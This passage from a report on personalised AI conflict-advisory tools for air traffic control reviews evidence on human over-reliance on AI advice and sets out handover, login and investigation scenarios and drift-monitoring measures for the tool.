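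Strigini's team also show that improving a tool may barely reduce errors. In their illustrative figures for cancer screening, 90 per cent of cases are easy and 10 per cent difficult, and readers using the software miss 18.9 per cent of cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to fail on easy cases lowers this only to 18.7 per cent, because readers' decisions on those cases hardly depend on the software. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1 per cent. For a conflict tool, this suggests concentrating on the conflicts that a controller handles badly. Imitation instead works best where the controller is already consistent.

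### Evidence on over-reliance

The best data on shared errors come from medicine. *Reply to* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) analyses how 109 physicians diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, physicians who were right at first ended up wrong in 64 of 146 cases (44 per cent). Those who had made the same mistake as the AI stayed wrong in 131 of 150 (87 per cent). Many of them might have kept their diagnosis without advice, so the AI did not necessarily cause those errors. But the result shows that human review gives little protection when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake.

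The AI helped the group as a whole, reducing wrong diagnoses from 509 to 413 out of 1,508. Among the 15 best physicians, however, wrong diagnoses rose from 26 to 38 out of 205. Some of that rise may be chance, because the researchers picked these physicians for their high scores. An assessor of forty profiles should still ask for separate results for the best controllers.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. In the statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 when it was close to the expert's mistaken estimate and 0.43 when it was further away. Experts were also more confident when the two agreed. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers analysed only cases in which the final answer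 was wrong and selected the two groups by different rules. Time pressure increased overall reliance on the AI but weakened the link between reliance and agreement.

To tell influence from coincidence, researchers need to know how often people make the same mistake without seeing the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' diagnoses matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40 per cent) when the software hid it. The difference was not statistically significant, and much of the agreement was evidently coincidence. The effect was clearer in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists missed 2.7 per cent of abnormalities without AI, and 20.7 to 33.0 per cent when the AI wrongly reported that there were none.

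Over-reliance is not universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials and US military cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the degree of over-reliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. None of these studies used advice fitted to the individual, so the 60 per cent in the example above remains a guess.

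Aviation offers some smaller pieces of evidence. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose an airport using a support system that ignored heavy traffic at Hanover. Only three of the pilots who received recommendations disregarded them, and two of those three were the ones who had thought of the traffic. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students did a simulated control task in which software handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly. Students whose software solved conflicts by itself took longer to deal with the ones it missed than students whose software only highlighted possible conflicts. Tired or overloaded students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts. Advisory tools leave the final decision to the controller, so the delay might be shorter, but controllers would still need practice without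 the tool.

The interface can make the problem worse. In an experiment with 2,784 people, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. A controller who rejects an advisory always has to find another solution, so the tool should not also require a typed reason.

*AI and XAI second opinion* (2025) recommends that doctors decide before they consult an AI. MAHALO's designers advise the opposite order for controllers, with the advisory shown before the controller has made up their mind. Deciding first would also remove most of the time saving, since the controller would already have solved the conflict. The centre could have controllers decide first in simulator training and keep showing the advisory first in live traffic, where it is faster.

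### Four situations in the control room

#### A shift handover

At 14:00, the outgoing controller accepts an advisory that turns aircraft B ten degrees left until 14:07, when B should resume its original heading. A colleague takes over at 14:03, and the reminder to turn B back disappears when the outgoing controller logs out. At 14:05, the tool responds to a new conflict by suggesting a heading for aircraft C that should keep C 8 NM to the left of B, assuming that B turns back on time.

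If B turns back three minutes late, it will be 3.9 NM further left than predicted and only about 4 NM from C. Both profiles' options passed the check, but the check relied on a plan the new controller did not know about.

The tool should therefore attach unfinished manoeuvres to the aircraft, not to the controller's login, and the new controller should confirm each one before taking over. The check could also test every option as if nobody will give the remaining instruction. That test would have rejected the heading for C.

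#### A two-person sector team

In many en-route sectors, an executive controller talks to the pilots while a planning controller agrees entry and exit conditions with neighbouring sectors. The tool could use either person's profile or a blend. Forty controllers make 780 possible pairs, far too many to test separately, but in the ranking design the common check covers them all.

A good reason to use only the executive's profile is that the planner has different habits and may notice an error that looks normal to the executive. If the planner had time to look at one advisory in five and independently caught 95 per cent of the unsafe ones among them, the number of unsafe advisories followed each year would fall from 26 to 21. A blended profile would also copy some of the planner's habits, which could reduce this benefit.

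#### A mistaken login

Suppose a controller sits down at a workstation where a colleague is still logged in. With the ranking design, the advice still passes the common check, but it follows the colleague's style, and the tool records the controller's decisions under the colleague's name. If engineers later retrain the colleague's profile on those decisions, the error will persist in the profile after the shift ends.

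The tool could hardly detect a wrong login from acceptance rates alone. Even if acceptance fell from 77.8 to 66.7 per cent with a colleague's style, as in the 2016 experiment described earlier, it would take about 90 conflicts on average, or nine shifts at ten advisories a shift, before the evidence favoured a wrong login by twenty to one. Checking the login against the roster and showing the controller's name beside the advisory would catch the error much faster.

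#### An incident investigation

After a loss of separation, investigators need to know which options the tool generated, which passed the check, how the profile ranked them and what the controller did. They also need the wind forecast, the list of unfinished manoeuvres, the login and the roster.

Investigators could then replay the situation with all forty profiles. If the tool ranks the same unsafe option first for 38 of them, the fault probably lies in the shared software or its data. If it does so for only one, investigators should look at that profile and also ask why the check let the option through.

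It is harder to establish whether the controller would have made the same mistake without the tool. The profile predicts the controller's choices, but it is unreliable here if engineers retrained it on decisions that the tool had influenced. Decisions the controller made before the tool was introduced, or in conflicts where the tool withheld its advisory, are better evidence.

### What to monitor, and how late the warning comes

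*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes drift monitoring as continuously checking a model's inputs and outputs for departures from the behaviour established in training. It notes that practical post-deployment guidance is still vague or left to developers and operators. The centre and its assessor would therefore have to choose their own measures.

The table estimates how long three of them would take to reveal a change. Each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The last column assumes that the change affects all forty controllers equally.

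| Change | Advisories needed | One controller | Whole centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted distance shifts by 0.3 NM | 70 | 7 shifts | Under a day |
| Share of advisories altered or rejected rises from 20 to 30 per cent | 110 | 11 shifts | Under a day |
| Unsafe advisories double from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 4½ years | 6 weeks |

The most dangerous change takes the longest to detect. By the time the centre could detect that one controller's rate had doubled, engineers would have replaced that controller's model about nine times. Pooling data from all forty controllers would not help, because one controller's doubled rate raises the centre's average only from 1 to 1.025 in 1,000. The assessor should therefore insist on early indicators, above all the difference between predicted and actual separation. When a controller changes an advisory, engineers would have to recalculate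 the predicted separation for the instruction actually given.

Monitoring forty controllers separately also produces false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per controller, an average of two controllers will trigger one in each round of tests even if nothing has changed. Lowering the rate to 1 in 1,000 extends the wait for the altered-or-rejected measure from 11 shifts to 26, about a quarter of a model's six months in service.

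A fall in rejections needs as much attention as a rise, because it may mean that the advice has improved or that the controller has stopped checking it. Planted errors in annual simulator sessions and conflicts in which the tool withholds its advisory can help tell these apart. The assessor could also ask for a monthly count of conflicts outside the tested range of angles, speeds and traffic, which may reveal a change in the traffic before any advice goes wrong.

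Each measure needs an agreed response. If predicted distances become less accurate, the centre should widen the check's safety margin for everyone the same day. If one controller's decisions drift from their profile, the centre can switch that person to a group ranking between shifts while engineers investigate. An unsafe advisory that has passed the check is more serious because the fault could affect all forty controllers, so the centre should turn the advisories off until engineers find the cause.
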